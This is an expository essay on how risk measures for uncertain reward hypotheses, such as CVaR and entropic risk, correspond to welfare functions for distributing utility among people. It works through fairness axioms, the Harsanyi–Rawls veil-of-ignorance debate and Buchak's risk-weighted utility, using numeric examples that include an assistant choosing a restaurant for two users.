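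These mixtures can be used to compare how cautious different rules are. *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (2024) defines a family of scores, the simplest of which is the average of 1 − q over the mixture. This score is a Gini coefficient that measures how unequal the weights are. It is 0 for the mean, 1 for the minimum and 1 − q for a single CVaR. Rules with the same score can still produce different rankings. CVaR at q = 0.5 and an equal mixture of the mean and the minimum both score 0.5, but in the table CVaR gives w = 0.2 and ranks A highest, while the mixture gives w = 0.55 and ranks B highest.

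### Concave functions of utility

In rank-weighted welfare, a person's weight depends on how many people are worse off. *Prioritarianism* makes it depend on how well off the person is in absolute terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* defines the prioritarian score of an outcome as

g(u<sub>1</sub>) + g(u<sub>2</sub>) + … + g(u<sub>n</sub>)

where g is strictly increasing and strictly concave. An extra unit of utility always raises the score, but by less if the recipient is already well off. Utilitarians use concave functions too, usually of income, because an extra hundred dollars does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. The prioritarian function applies to utility itself, so it gives further priority after the analyst has already taken that effect into account.

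The matching risk measure is the expected value of a concave function of the return, the standard way economists model a risk-averse investor. The link can be substantive as well as formal. Adler and Holtug (2025), in *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, list premises under which ranking each individual's prospects by the expected value of a concave function leads to a prioritarian ranking of outcomes that uses the same function.

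The sum of square roots is about 28.5 for A, 25.8 for B and 22.4 for C, so A comes first. B comes first under the sum of logarithms, which is about 18.9 for B, 16.1 for C and minus infinity for A, because the logarithm falls without limit as utility approaches zero. These totals are hard to compare with each other, so economists convert them into an *equally distributed equivalent*, the level that would give the same total if everybody had it. For a gamble, the same calculation gives the *certainty equivalent*, the sure return that is as good as the gamble.

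Atkinson's family of welfare functions has the equivalent

[average of u<sup>r</sup>]<sup>1/r</sup>

for r no greater than 1, with the geometric mean at r = 0. Setting r = 1 gives the ordinary mean, r = 0.5 corresponds to the sum of square roots, and r = 0 to the sum of logarithms. As r falls towards minus infinity, the value approaches the minimum. In the table, A comes first for r above about 0.26, B from there down to about −10, and C below that. Atkinson's index of inequality is one minus the ratio of the equivalent to the mean. At r = 0.5, A's equivalent is 8.1 and its mean is 9, so the index is 0.1. The planner would sacrifice a tenth of all utility in order to share out the rest equally.

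Rigobon instead interpolates between the two ends using an exponential function. Applied to utilities, his formula is the entropic risk measure that Hahami and colleagues used for ensembles of reward models. A ranks first when the parameter β is above about 3.4, B when it is between about 0.44 and 3.4, and C when it is below about 0.44.

The next table collects the results, with the concave sums converted into equivalents.

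| Welfare function | Matching risk measure | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian average | expectation | 9 | 6.7 | 5 | A |
| Standard Gini | spectral risk measure | 8.1 | 6.43 | 5 | A |
| Average of the worst-off fifth | CVaR at q = 0.2 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | B |
| Sum of square roots | certainty equivalent, r = 0.5 | 8.1 | 6.66 | 5 | A |
| Sum of logarithms | certainty equivalent, r = 0 | 0 | 6.62 | 5 | B |
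| Exponential sum | entropic risk measure, β = 2 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 5 | B |
| Maximin | worst case | 0 | 4 | 5 | C |

Under the logarithm, A's single zero would give it the lowest possible score even if the other nine people had a million each. CVaR at q = 0.2 never gives person 10 more than half the weight.

### Matching the axioms

Matching welfare functions and risk measures also satisfy corresponding conditions. In *Fairness risk measures*, Williamson and Menon (2019) wanted a classifier, such as one that predicts who will repay a loan, to do about equally well for different groups. They listed seven conditions that a rule for combining the groups' losses should meet, and observed that any rule meeting them is a coherent risk measure. The table gives five of these conditions, restated for utilities, where higher is better.

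| Condition | For uncertain returns | For people |
|---|---|---|
| Law invariance / anonymity | only the distribution of returns matters | swapping two people's utilities changes nothing |
| Monotonicity / Pareto | a higher return under every hypothesis never lowers the score | if nobody loses, the score does not fall |
| Aversity / inequality aversion | an uncertain return scores less than a sure return equal to its mean | an unequal distribution scores less than an equal one with the same mean |
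| Translation invariance | adding 1 to every return adds 1 to the score | adding 1 to everyone's utility adds 1 to the score |
| Positive homogeneity | doubling every return doubles the score | doubling everyone's utility doubles the score |

Law invariance, in the first row, is a technical condition that can become a moral one. Burgh and Melo say that without it, a planner's rule could favour particular people instead of particular distributions, so they treat it as the usual requirement of impartiality. It isn't a moral requirement for reward hypotheses, because a hypothesis can't be wronged by being treated differently from another with equal credence.

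Aversity is a fairly weak form of inequality aversion. CVaR satisfies it for every q below 1, yet some Pigou–Dalton transfers leave CVaR unchanged. Suppose four people have 1, 5, 8 and 9, and q = 0.5. Moving 2 units from the second person to the first gives 3, 3, 8 and 9. CVaR is 3 before and after, because it is utilitarian within the worst-off fraction q. The standard Gini and the prioritarian sums do improve with this transfer.

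The concave rules differ on the last two conditions. Atkinson's equivalents double when everybody's utility doubles, but they are not translation invariant, as Burgh and Melo note of the matching certainty equivalents. Adding 1 to every cell of the table raises the sum of logarithms to about 21.6 for A and 20.3 for B, so A overtakes B. The entropic measure is translation invariant, but a change of units can alter its ranking. Rank-weighted rules, including CVaR, satisfy both conditions.

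Williamson and Menon also require convexity. They argue that without it, an engineer could make a classifier look fairer just by splitting the population more finely. The remaining condition, lower semicontinuity, is a technical one about limits.

### CVaR over subgroup losses

Williamson and Menon's main example is CVaR. They compute the average loss for each subgroup and minimize the average over the worst fraction q of subgroups. As q approaches 0, this average becomes the largest subgroup loss, and minimizing it is Rawls's maximin applied to groups. As q approaches 1, it becomes the average over all subgroups. Williamson and Menon identify this case, when the groups have equal weight, with the principle of the economist John Harsanyi, whose impartial observer imagines an equal chance of being anyone. Rigobon calls maximin over groups Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them,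 since it uses each group's average.

The formula that Williamson and Menon print for a finite number of groups does not fit these limits. Their parameter α is 1 − q, and the formula averages the nα largest losses out of n, rounded up. The correct number follows directly from q. Each group makes up 1/n of the total, so the worst fraction q contains nq groups. If nq is a whole number k, CVaR is the average of the k largest losses. Otherwise, write nq as a whole number k plus a remainder f, and let L<sub>[i]</sub> be the i-th largest loss:

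CVaR<sub>q</sub> = (L<sub>[1]</sub> + … + L<sub>[k]</sub> + f · L<sub>[k+1]</sub>) / (nq)

Suppose four groups have losses of 6, 3, 2 and 1. At q = 0.75, the correct value is the average of the three largest losses, about 3.67, but the printed formula takes only the largest and gives 6. Near q = 0, the correct value is 6, but the printed formula averages all four losses and gives 3. The training objective divides by n(1 − α), which equals nq, so it does not have this error.

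They tested the method on a synthetic dataset and on the Adult dataset, with gender as the sensitive feature, for q from 0.9 down to 0.1. Accuracy and the gap between the groups' true positive rates both fell as q fell. The trade-off was about as good as that of an existing method for fair classification. But two groups are a poor test of CVaR. When they have equal weight, CVaR equals the worse-off group's loss for every q of 0.5 or less, so five of the nine settings have the same maximin objective, and the other four blend the maximum and the mean.

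### An adversary who changes the weights

CVaR has a second form, which makes no mention of sorting or tails. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the population share of utility u<sub>i</sub>. An adversary picks new weights v<sub>i</sub> to make the average as low as possible:

CVaR<sub>q</sub> = min over v of Σ v<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub>, with 0 ≤ v<sub>i</sub> ≤ p<sub>i</sub>/q and Σ v<sub>i</sub> = 1

The adversary may raise anyone's weight to at most 1/q times its original value and must take the extra weight from other people. For policy B at q = 0.2, each person's weight can rise from 0.1 to at most 0.5. The adversary puts 0.5 on the person with 4 and the other 0.5 on somebody with 7, which again gives 5.5. At q = 1, the adversary cannot change the weights, so the result is the mean. As q approaches 0, the adversary can put all the weight on the worst-off person.

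This form also shows that CVaR may do little to protect a small group. If a group makes up 1% of the population and q = 0.2, its weight cannot exceed 5%. A policy that gives that group 0 and everyone else 10 still has a CVaR of 9.5.

*Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2023) derives several welfare functions from such an adversary. In its version of Rawls's thought experiment, a "Dæmon" designs a world, and an "Angel" then decides whose life the Dæmon will lead in it. An Angel with a free choice picks the worst life, so the Dæmon should maximize minimum welfare. If the Angel has to use the actual population shares, the Dæmon should maximize average welfare. If the Angel must leave each person at least a fixed fraction of their original weight, the result is a mixture of the mean and the minimum. If the Angel has a fixed list of weights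 and can only choose who gets which, the result is rank-weighted welfare.

For reward hypotheses, the same adversary naturally represents error in the designer's credences, which may be wrong by a factor of up to 1/q. CVaR is the average return under the least favourable error. With people, this reading makes sense if nobody knows the true population shares, for instance because the feedback came from an unrepresentative sample. But we can give the worst-off more weight without doubting how many of them there are. Cousins distinguishes fairness from robustness, and points out that rank-weighted welfare also follows from fairness axioms that have nothing to do with robustness.

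### Gains above the tail

At q = 0.2, raising eight of the sevens in policy B to 100 would leave its CVaR at 5.5, because the bottom fifth would still be a 4 and a 7. So CVaR satisfies the Pareto condition in the table, that the score must not fall if nobody loses, but fails the stronger condition that it must rise if somebody gains and nobody loses. Maximin has a more severe form of the same defect.

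The loss can be substantial even when the gains would leave somebody slightly worse off. Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, compare two models that affect five people. One gives everybody a benefit of 0.8, and the other gives 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. They prefer the second, since one person loses 0.02 and everybody else gains at least 0.1. Their measure, the average of a concave power of each person's benefit, also ranks it higher. Maximin ranks the equal distribution first, and so does CVaR for any q below 0.24.

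Putting some weight on the mean fixes the defect. *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) describes a rule that combines the groups' risks by mixing the mean with CVaR. Brown and colleagues used the same blend for reward hypotheses, with λ as the share of the mean. The adversary can't reduce anyone's weight below λ times their original share. Any gain therefore raises the score, although a gain above the tail raises it by only λ times as much as it raises the mean.

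### People whom the choice does not affect

The other difference between CVaR and prioritarian welfare is harder to fix. Suppose there are four people and q = 0.5. Policy X gives the first two people utilities of 2 and 6, and policy Y gives them 3 and 4. The third and fourth people get the same under both policies, so their utilities seem irrelevant to the choice between X and Y.

| Utility of each unaffected person | Bottom two under X | CVaR of X | Bottom two under Y | CVaR of Y | Better policy |
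|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 and 6 | 4 | 3 and 4 | 3.5 | X |
| 2.5 | 2 and 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 | Y |

When the unaffected people have 10 each, the first two people are the bottom half, and X gives them a higher total than Y does. When the unaffected people have 2.5 each, the bottom half under X includes one of them instead of the person with 6, and the bottom half under Y consists of the two unaffected people. The advantage of 6 over 4 then no longer counts, because both values are above the bottom half.

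A prioritarian sum cannot reverse in this way, because the unaffected people add the same amount to both totals. The sum of square roots puts X first in both cases, and the sum of logarithms ranks X and Y equal in both, since 2 × 6 = 3 × 4. Philosophers call this independence from unaffected people *separability*, and Heidari and colleagues adopt it as an axiom under the name "independence of unconcerned agents". Together with continuity, anonymity and a Pareto condition, separability implies that a welfare function ranks outcomes by summing the same function of each person's benefit. So no choice of g makes prioritarian welfare match CVaR at any q that can produce such reversals. Blending in the mean doesn't restore separability, since the ranking in this example still reverses for any λ below 0.5.

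Whether this reversal counts against CVaR depends on what fairness is about. If it is about people's relative positions, the reversal may be right, because somebody with 3 is near the bottom of a society where others have 10, but not of one where others have 2.5. For a prioritarian, that comparison is irrelevant, since a benefit to this person matters equally in both societies. The same reversal occurs when the columns are reward hypotheses, where it conflicts with the principle, accepted by many decision theorists, that outcomes that are the same under every option should not affect the choice.

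Cousins reports that only the two extremes, the utilitarian average and the egalitarian minimum, satisfy both the axioms for rank-weighted welfare and those for the Atkinson-type means, so a designer who wants something in between can't find a rule that belongs to both families. A developer who compares two versions of an assistant by CVaR could get a different answer after both become better or worse for one group of users, even if the two versions serve that group equally well before and after the change.

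## Whether caution about risk justifies priority for the worst off

A reason for using a formula in one problem may not justify using it in another. The best-known attempt to give a common reason is the *veil of ignorance*. Someone chooses between ways of running a society without knowing which of its members she will be, so each distribution of good and bad lives is a gamble to her. If the argument works, priority for the worst off is just caution about this gamble, and a designer who can defend CVaR over reward hypotheses already has much of the argument for using it over stakeholders.

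Harsanyi published one version in 1953. Rawls published another a few years later, and in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he called the chooser's situation the *original position*. Harsanyi thought the chooser would want the highest average utility, whereas Rawls thought she would secure basic liberties first and then make the least advantaged as well off as possible.

### The argument, premise by premise

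1. The right distribution is the one that an impartial person would choose.
2. A person chooses impartially if she does not know which member of society she will be.
3. She should assume an equal chance of being each member.
4. She should rank the resulting gambles by whatever rule is right for gambles in general.

The right rule for distributions is therefore the right rule for gambles, with population shares in place of probabilities. Policy A is evaluated as a gamble with a 90% chance of 10 and a 10% chance of 0.

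Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, illustrates the idea with a man who prefers capitalism because it makes him rich, while socialism would make him a minor official. That is a personal preference. To make a moral judgement, he must choose as though he had the same chance, 1/n, of being in each place in a society of n people, and imagine having the tastes of whoever is in that place. For example, we should judge a dormitory menu heavy in fish by whether the students like fish, not by whether we do.

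Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, give the formal version, the *impartial observer theorem*. It assumes that the observer's choices between gambles satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which are consistency conditions implying that she maximizes the expected value of some utility function. It also assumes that she ranks social policies as she would rank equal-chance gambles on being each person under them, and that if she knew which person she would be, she would rank policies as that person does. Social welfare is then

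W = (1/n)(U<sub>1</sub> + U<sub>2</sub> + … + U<sub>n</sub>)

where U<sub>i</sub> is a utility function that represents person i's own choices between gambles.

Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, doubts that utilitarianism follows from impartiality by this reasoning. The step from impartiality to ignorance is not logically compelling, and the step from ignorance to equal chances is even more open to objection, since complete ignorance does not favour any particular set of probabilities. If observers may use different probabilities, each has her own weighted sum of utilities.

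Harsanyi also offers a moral reading of the equal chances, in which they express the principle that everybody's interests have the same initial weight. This reading is more plausible, but it assumes some of the fairness in the premises. It also makes the equal chances different from credences in reward hypotheses. A designer should lower their credence in a hypothesis that fits Alice's behaviour badly, but nothing we learn about person 10's wishes could reduce her weight below one tenth.

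### Three rules for one gamble

The philosopher Lara Buchak accepts the equal chances but disagrees with both Harsanyi and Rawls about the rule for gambles. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) compares the three views using the example of a woman who is thinking of leaving a dull, stable job, which has a utility of 4, for a start-up. If she joins, there is a 20% chance that the company fails and she gets 1, a 50% chance that she gets 4, a 29% chance that she gets 6 and a 1% chance that she gets 7. The same numbers can describe a choice between a society in which everybody has 4 and one in which 20% of people have 1, 50% have 4, 29% have 6 and 1% have 7.

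Harsanyi's chooser maximizes expected utility. The start-up job has an expected utility of 4.01, so she takes it, and behind the veil she chooses the unequal society. She may still be cautious about money, because each extra dollar adds less utility the more she has, but she can't be cautious about utility itself.

In Rawls's version, the choosers have no probabilities for the positions they might occupy, so he argues that they should use maximin. They then compare a worst case of 1 with a sure 4 and choose equality. Lazzati and Metelli also gave a lack of probabilities as their reason for planning for the worst case over reward functions. Rawls adds two further conditions for using maximin: the choosers care little about gains above the level they can guarantee, and all the alternatives have much worse possible outcomes. The choice among policies A, B and C in the table fails the last condition,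 because C guarantees 5 and the worst outcome under B is 4, only slightly lower.

Buchak's own rule is *risk-weighted expected utility*. Start with what the gamble guarantees, then add each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much:

u<sub>1</sub> + r(p<sub>2</sub>)(u<sub>2</sub> − u<sub>1</sub>) + r(p<sub>3</sub>)(u<sub>3</sub> − u<sub>2</sub>) + …

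Here u<sub>1</sub> is the lowest utility, u<sub>2</sub> the next lowest, and p<sub>2</sub> the probability of getting u<sub>2</sub> or better. The start-up guarantees a utility of 1, adds at least 3 with probability 0.8, another 2 with probability 0.3, and another 1 with probability 0.01. If r(p) = p, the total is the expected utility. With r(p) = p<sup>2</sup>, the total is 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.10.

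| Rule behind the veil | Unequal society | Everybody at 4 | Resulting welfare function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility (Harsanyi) | 4.01 | 4 | utilitarian average |
| Maximin (Rawls) | 1 | 4 | maximin |
| Risk-weighted utility with r(p) = p<sup>2</sup> (Buchak) | 3.10 | 4 | rank-weighted welfare |

In the table of policies, r(p) = p<sup>2</sup> gives the same scores as the standard Gini weights. CVaR's risk function is zero until p exceeds 1 − q and then rises in a straight line to 1, so CVaR ignores gains above the tail. Buchak thinks everybody's well-being must count for something, so her conclusion rules out pure CVaR for any q below 1, but not the blend of CVaR with the mean.

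Buchak also holds that many attitudes to risk are rational, which leaves the choosers without a common r. She finds one by considering how we choose for other people. In her example, an acquaintance's sore shoulder is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave moderate pain from a spasm and mild pain from a pulled muscle. You might reasonably try heat on yourself, but if you don't know your acquaintance's attitude to risk, you should choose ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

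Buchak generalizes this as the *Risk Principle*. Under this principle, someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. If all the choosers behind the veil have this default attitude, they agree on one rank-weighted welfare function. Buchak does not put a number on the limit of reasonable caution, so the argument supports giving priority to the worst off but does not determine how much priority a developer should give them.

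### Harsanyi's case against maximin

Suppose a man in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but the Chicago job requires him to fly out tomorrow. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires him to stay, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the job. Harsanyi says that anyone who took the principle seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

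He thinks maximin distributes resources no better. Suppose a doctor has only enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover completely, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. Maximin gives the drug to the cancer patient. In another case, a society can spend its surplus on teaching higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or on training that would bring a trivial improvement to someone with a severe intellectual disability. Maximin requires the training, however much more the first person would benefit from the mathematics.

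Harsanyi argues that a maximin chooser behaves as if the worst case were certain or nearly so. Refusing to name a probability does not avoid this objection, because choices can reveal the probabilities people act on. If someone is offered either $100 if a candidate wins an election or $100 if the candidate loses, their choice shows whether they act as though the candidate's chance of winning is above or below one half. In the table of policies, someone who maximizes expected utility would choose C only if she thought her chance of being person 10 was at least two in three, but with ten people it is one in ten.

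Rawls replies that every theory has counterexamples and that we should look for the best overall approximation. This defence is weak because Harsanyi's examples concern the central principle, not a detail of its application. A better defence is that Rawls wanted a principle for the basic institutions of a society, not for distributing a single drug. But a developer can't easily borrow this defence, because deciding how a chatbot should answer questions about student grants is more like the doctor's decision than like writing a constitution.

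Rawls and Harsanyi also disagree about who could object. Rawls thinks utilitarianism asks too much of the worst off, who must accept less so that people who already have more can gain even more. Harsanyi answers that under maximin everyone else has a legitimate complaint, since they may lose something important so that one person gains a tiny benefit. Buchak accepts both points. She thinks the better off can easily give up 10 units if the worse off gain 20, and fairly easily give up 20 if the worse off gain 10, but perhaps not 2,000 for that same gain of 10.

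Rawls also objects to the utilities that Harsanyi averages, which come from choices between gambles. He thinks they express people's taste for gambling, which has no moral importance. Harsanyi counters with the example of someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. He infers that $1,000 matters at least a thousand times as much to this person as $5, and thinks justice should take such differences into account. But this inference depends on expected-utility theory. If the person's risk function is r(p) = √p, one of Buchak's examples of a taste for risk, the $1,000 need only matter about 32 times as much as the $5. So a different theory of risk can change the utilities as well as the rule for combining them.

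Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, defends against Buchak Rawls's refusal to let the choosers behind the veil use probabilities. To turn equal chances of being each person into chances of occupying each social position, the choosers must know how many people would be in each position under each set of principles. Weithman doubts that anybody could know this for a whole society, because it depends on wages, technology, people's tastes and much else. Buchak argued in 2023 that knowing the sizes of social classes would not make the choosers favour themselves, so this information need not be hidden from them. In Weithman's view, fundamental principles of justice must meet more demanding ideals than impartiality, and these ideals rule out such information.

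He allows that Buchak's rule may suit other distributive questions, and training one assistant for an existing group of users looks like one of them. The developer can estimate the population shares, though the estimates may be wrong. In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) argues more generally that neither Rawls nor Harsanyi has made a mistake in decision theory. Rawls's choosers represent autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality, while Harsanyi's represent an ideal of impersonality. If Moehler is right, deciding whether to use probabilities is itself a moral decision.

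### Why impartiality alone may not help the worst off

The veil can also favour people who are already better off. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2004), in *Impartiality, Solidarity, and Priority in the Theory of Justice*, consider Andrea and Bob, who have one unit of wealth to share. Bob has a disability and needs twice as much wealth as Andrea to be equally well off. Neither is averse to risk. If Andrea gets W, her welfare is W and Bob's is (1 − W)/2, so an observer with an even chance of being either of them maximizes

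½W + ½(1 − W)/2 = ¼ + W/4

This is highest at W = 1. Andrea gets everything and Bob gets nothing, because she turns wealth into welfare more efficiently.

Aversion to risk improves Bob's share. Economists often measure it by *relative risk aversion*. At a value of 1, doubling someone's wealth halves the worth of an extra dollar to them, and at 2 it cuts that worth to a quarter. If Andrea and Bob share the same constant value, the observer divides the wealth like this:

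| Relative risk aversion | Andrea's share | Bob's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 41% | 59% |
| 3 | 39% | 61% |

Moreno-Ternero and Roemer define priority here as giving the disabled person at least as much wealth as the able one, which happens only when relative risk aversion is 1 or more. They don't think people are cautious enough for the veil to secure priority in general, since many take life-threatening risks. Ronald Dworkin's version of the veil, which hides people's talents but not their attitudes to risk and lets them buy insurance against turning out to be disabled, doesn't help either. In an example with a relative risk aversion of 0.5, the able person, Andrea, still ends up with two-thirds of the wealth. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer conclude that justice requires another principle besides impartiality, such as solidarity. The title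 of their later article, *The Veil of Ignorance Violates Priority* (2008), states the veil's failure more bluntly.

But these results assume expected utility, and a chooser who is cautious about utility itself would treat Bob differently. Moving a little wealth from Andrea to Bob lowers her welfare by twice as much as it raises his. The chooser will still make the transfer if they give the worse-off position more than twice the weight of the better-off one. With r(p) = p<sup>2</sup>, the weights are ¾ and ¼, so the chooser keeps transferring wealth until the two are equally well off, at which point Bob has two-thirds of the wealth. CVaR gives the same result for any q below 0.75. Whether the veil favours Bob therefore depends on how cautious we assume the chooser is, which impartiality alone doesn't determine.

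### How people treat risk and inequality

If attitudes to risk determined the right distribution, we might expect people to treat gambles and distributions alike. Experiments can test this expectation, though they can't establish what justice requires. Daruvala and colleagues measured people's attitudes to gambles and to distributions separately, by asking them to choose between lotteries and between imagined societies. The median relative risk aversion was between 2 and 3. Someone in this range would accept a sure income of about $63,000 to $67,000 in place of an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000.

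At these values, Bob would get around 60% of the wealth in the example above. But most participants were also averse to inequality itself and would pay to live in a more equal society, which caution about their own income does not explain. Women and left-wing voters were more averse than others to both risk and inequality, so the two attitudes may be related, though they are distinct.

Estimates of aversion to income risk also don't carry over directly to a table of utilities. On Harsanyi's view, the utilities already include this aversion, so applying a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or 3 to them would count it twice.

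Buchak cites an experiment by Eric Nord that makes a more direct comparison. Nord's subjects evaluated distributions of health outcomes and gave the interests of the worst off about five times as much weight as those of the best off. Someone who applied those weights to a gamble with two equally likely results would give up one unit in the bad case only to gain at least five in the good case. Most of the subjects were less cautious about risk than that.

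Even five-to-one priority need not produce a very egalitarian choice. Suppose person 10 has five times the weight of each of the other nine. Policy A then scores about 6.4 and B about 5.9, so A still ranks higher. Switching from B to A takes 4 units from person 10 and gives the others 27 in total, so B ranks higher only if her weight is more than 6.75 times that of each other person.

### Compensation and separate lives

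Many philosophers think people are right to treat risks to one person differently from trade-offs between people. As Weithman recounts it, Rawls objects that utilitarianism applies a principle of choice for one person to a whole society, without taking seriously the distinction between persons. One person can sensibly accept a loss in one possible future for a gain in another, because both belong to the same life, but a gain to one person does not compensate someone else for a loss.

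If Buchak's acquaintance asks for heat and the muscle turns out to be pulled, he is in great pain, but he took that risk for the sake of his own relief. Suppose instead that a nurse has two patients, one with a spasm and the other with a pulled muscle, and can only give them both the same treatment. Heat would relieve the patient with the spasm and make the other much worse. The nurse can't tell the patient with the pulled muscle that the gamble was worth it, because that patient had nothing to gain from it.

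Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, argue that a theory of justice must respect both the *unity of the individual* and the *separateness of persons*. They think egalitarian theories do this better than prioritarian ones. Prioritarianism is vulnerable because its concave function can apply to one person's possible futures in the same way as to different people. A prioritarian who applies it this way when choosing for a single patient gives extra weight to the bad outcome, even if the patient would prefer to take the risk. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the separateness of persons*, argue that prioritarianism misses a shift in the moral weight of gains and losses between one-person and many-person cases. They argue that a concern with the amount of inequality in outcomes can't explain this shift either, so choosing a more egalitarian formula is not enough.

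One prioritarian reply, from Porter (2012) in *In Defence of the Priority View*, is that giving priority to the worse off responds to the separateness of persons rather than denying it. Another, in the paper *Prioritarianism*, accepts the shift but attributes it to autonomy. We should respect someone's choice about risks to their own life, but no such choice settles a conflict between two people. This explanation seems right for the patient who asks for heat, but it gives no guidance when we know nothing about the patient's wishes.

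Buchak's reply also gives consent an important role. People may take more or less risk than the default with their own lives, but nobody may move utility from one person to another just because they like taking risks. On this view, many attitudes to risk are acceptable, but only one set of weights for people is correct. This would also explain Nord's result, because the weights for people match the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, and most people are less cautious than that about themselves. But the experiment fits just as well with the view that fairness has nothing to do with risk.

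### Accidents of birth and life chances

*Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2009) shows where Harsanyi's argument assumes that the two attitudes are the same. Behind the veil, the observer faces an *identity lottery* over who she will be ("accidents of birth"). People in the society also face *outcome lotteries* over what happens to them ("life chances").

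Suppose two people want something they can't divide. Harsanyi's observer has an equal chance of being either person, so her chance of getting it is one half whether one of them just gets it or they toss a coin for it. She therefore doesn't care which method they use, but as Diamond objected in 1967, someone who values fairness might prefer the coin toss. Such a person may also care which of the two bears a risk, if one is more comfortable with it.

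Harsanyi's consistency axiom applies to every mixture of the two kinds of lottery. Grant and colleagues require each individual to be consistent only about outcome lotteries, and the observer only about identity lotteries. Her ranking then has the form

V = z<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>1</sub>(U<sub>1</sub>) + z<sub>2</sub>φ<sub>2</sub>(U<sub>2</sub>) + … + z<sub>n</sub>φ<sub>n</sub>(U<sub>n</sub>)

where z<sub>i</sub> is the probability of being person i, U<sub>i</sub> is that person's expected utility and φ<sub>i</sub> is an increasing function. The functions are concave exactly when the observer prefers life chances to accidents of birth. If she is indifferent between them, the formula reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities.

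The difference can reverse the choice between the policies in the table. Let φ be −e<sup>−u/2</sup> for everybody, which matches the entropic measure at β = 2. If the ten columns are people, the observer's equivalent values are about 4.5 for A and 6.4 for B, so she chooses B. If instead each person faces the whole row as a gamble, with a 10% chance of each column, everyone's expected utility is 9 under A and 6.7 under B, so she chooses A. Her choices are consistent even though the numbers in the table are the same, because she is averse to risk about who she will be but neutral about risk in what happens to that person. So premise 4 also requires the assumption that a gamble over who one will be deserves the same treatment as a gamble over what will happen to somebody. Defenders of the separateness of persons reject this assumption.

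### Possible Alices and actual people

Uncertainty about reward functions resembles an identity lottery in that a robot acting for Alice doesn't know which of several possible sets of preferences is hers, just as Harsanyi's observer doesn't know whose preferences she will have. But at most one of these sets is Alice's, so nobody suffers a loss that occurs only under a false hypothesis, whereas person 10 actually suffers a loss.

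So it is not unfair to weight hypothesis 10 by only its credence of 0.1. There is only one Alice, and the robot is trying to do well by her, so no possible Alice loses out for another's benefit. Any extra caution must be justified by her own attitude to risk, doubts about the credences, or a duty to be careful on her behalf, rather than by fairness between hypotheses.

The best reply begins with the duty to be careful. A robot that doesn't know how much risk Alice would accept is in the same position as the reader in Buchak's example of the injured acquaintance. It should use the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, and Buchak argues that a fair distribution among people uses that attitude too. Her reason for caution, that those who end up badly off are owed a stronger justification, applies both to one unlucky person and to the worst-off members of a society.

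The idea of compensation also applies less clearly to Alice than to an ordinary gambler. If she has always hated lava, there was never any real chance that the robot's route across it would suit her. The 90% chance reflected only the robot's evidence. In this respect she is like the patient whose muscle was already pulled when the nurse applied the heat.

This reply justifies being careful with Alice, and perhaps using the same q for hypotheses as for stakeholders when nobody knows her attitude to risk. But the two problems still differ. The designer can defend a loss to Alice as a good bet on her behalf, but can't defend a loss to person 10 that way. Alice can also change the default, because under the Risk Principle the robot should use her attitude to risk once it knows what that is.

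Leaving q and λ to the user, as Brown and colleagues do, makes sense if the user bears the risk. A company that sets q for its customers is choosing a risk for other people, and it can't justify a high q by pointing out that most of them would take the gamble. Buchak argues that even when we choose for a single stranger, a majority's willingness to take a risk is not a good enough reason to impose it if a sizeable minority would refuse.

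## Uncertainty and disagreement together

An assistant that serves several people is often unsure what each of them wants. Each hypothesis must then specify a utility function for every person, so a policy has a grid of numbers instead of a row, one for each person under each hypothesis. The designer still needs a single number for each policy, and the ranking can depend on whether she combines the people or the hypotheses first.

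### Three restaurants

Suppose an assistant is booking dinner for Ann and Ben and considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under hypothesis 1, Ann loves Thai food, Ben hates it, and they both love seafood. Under hypothesis 2, Ben loves Thai food, Ann hates it, and they both hate seafood. Under either hypothesis, they both find pizza passable.

| Policy | Ann, hypothesis 1 | Ben, hypothesis 1 | Ann, hypothesis 2 | Ben, hypothesis 2 |
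|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (Thai) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Q (seafood) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| R (pizza) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Four simple rules give four different answers.

| What the designer maximizes | P | Q | R | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lowest expected utility of any person | 5 | 5 | 4 | P and Q |
| expected utility of whoever is worst off | 0 | 5 | 4 | Q |
| average utility under the worst hypothesis | 5 | 0 | 4 | P |
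| lowest of the four cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | R |

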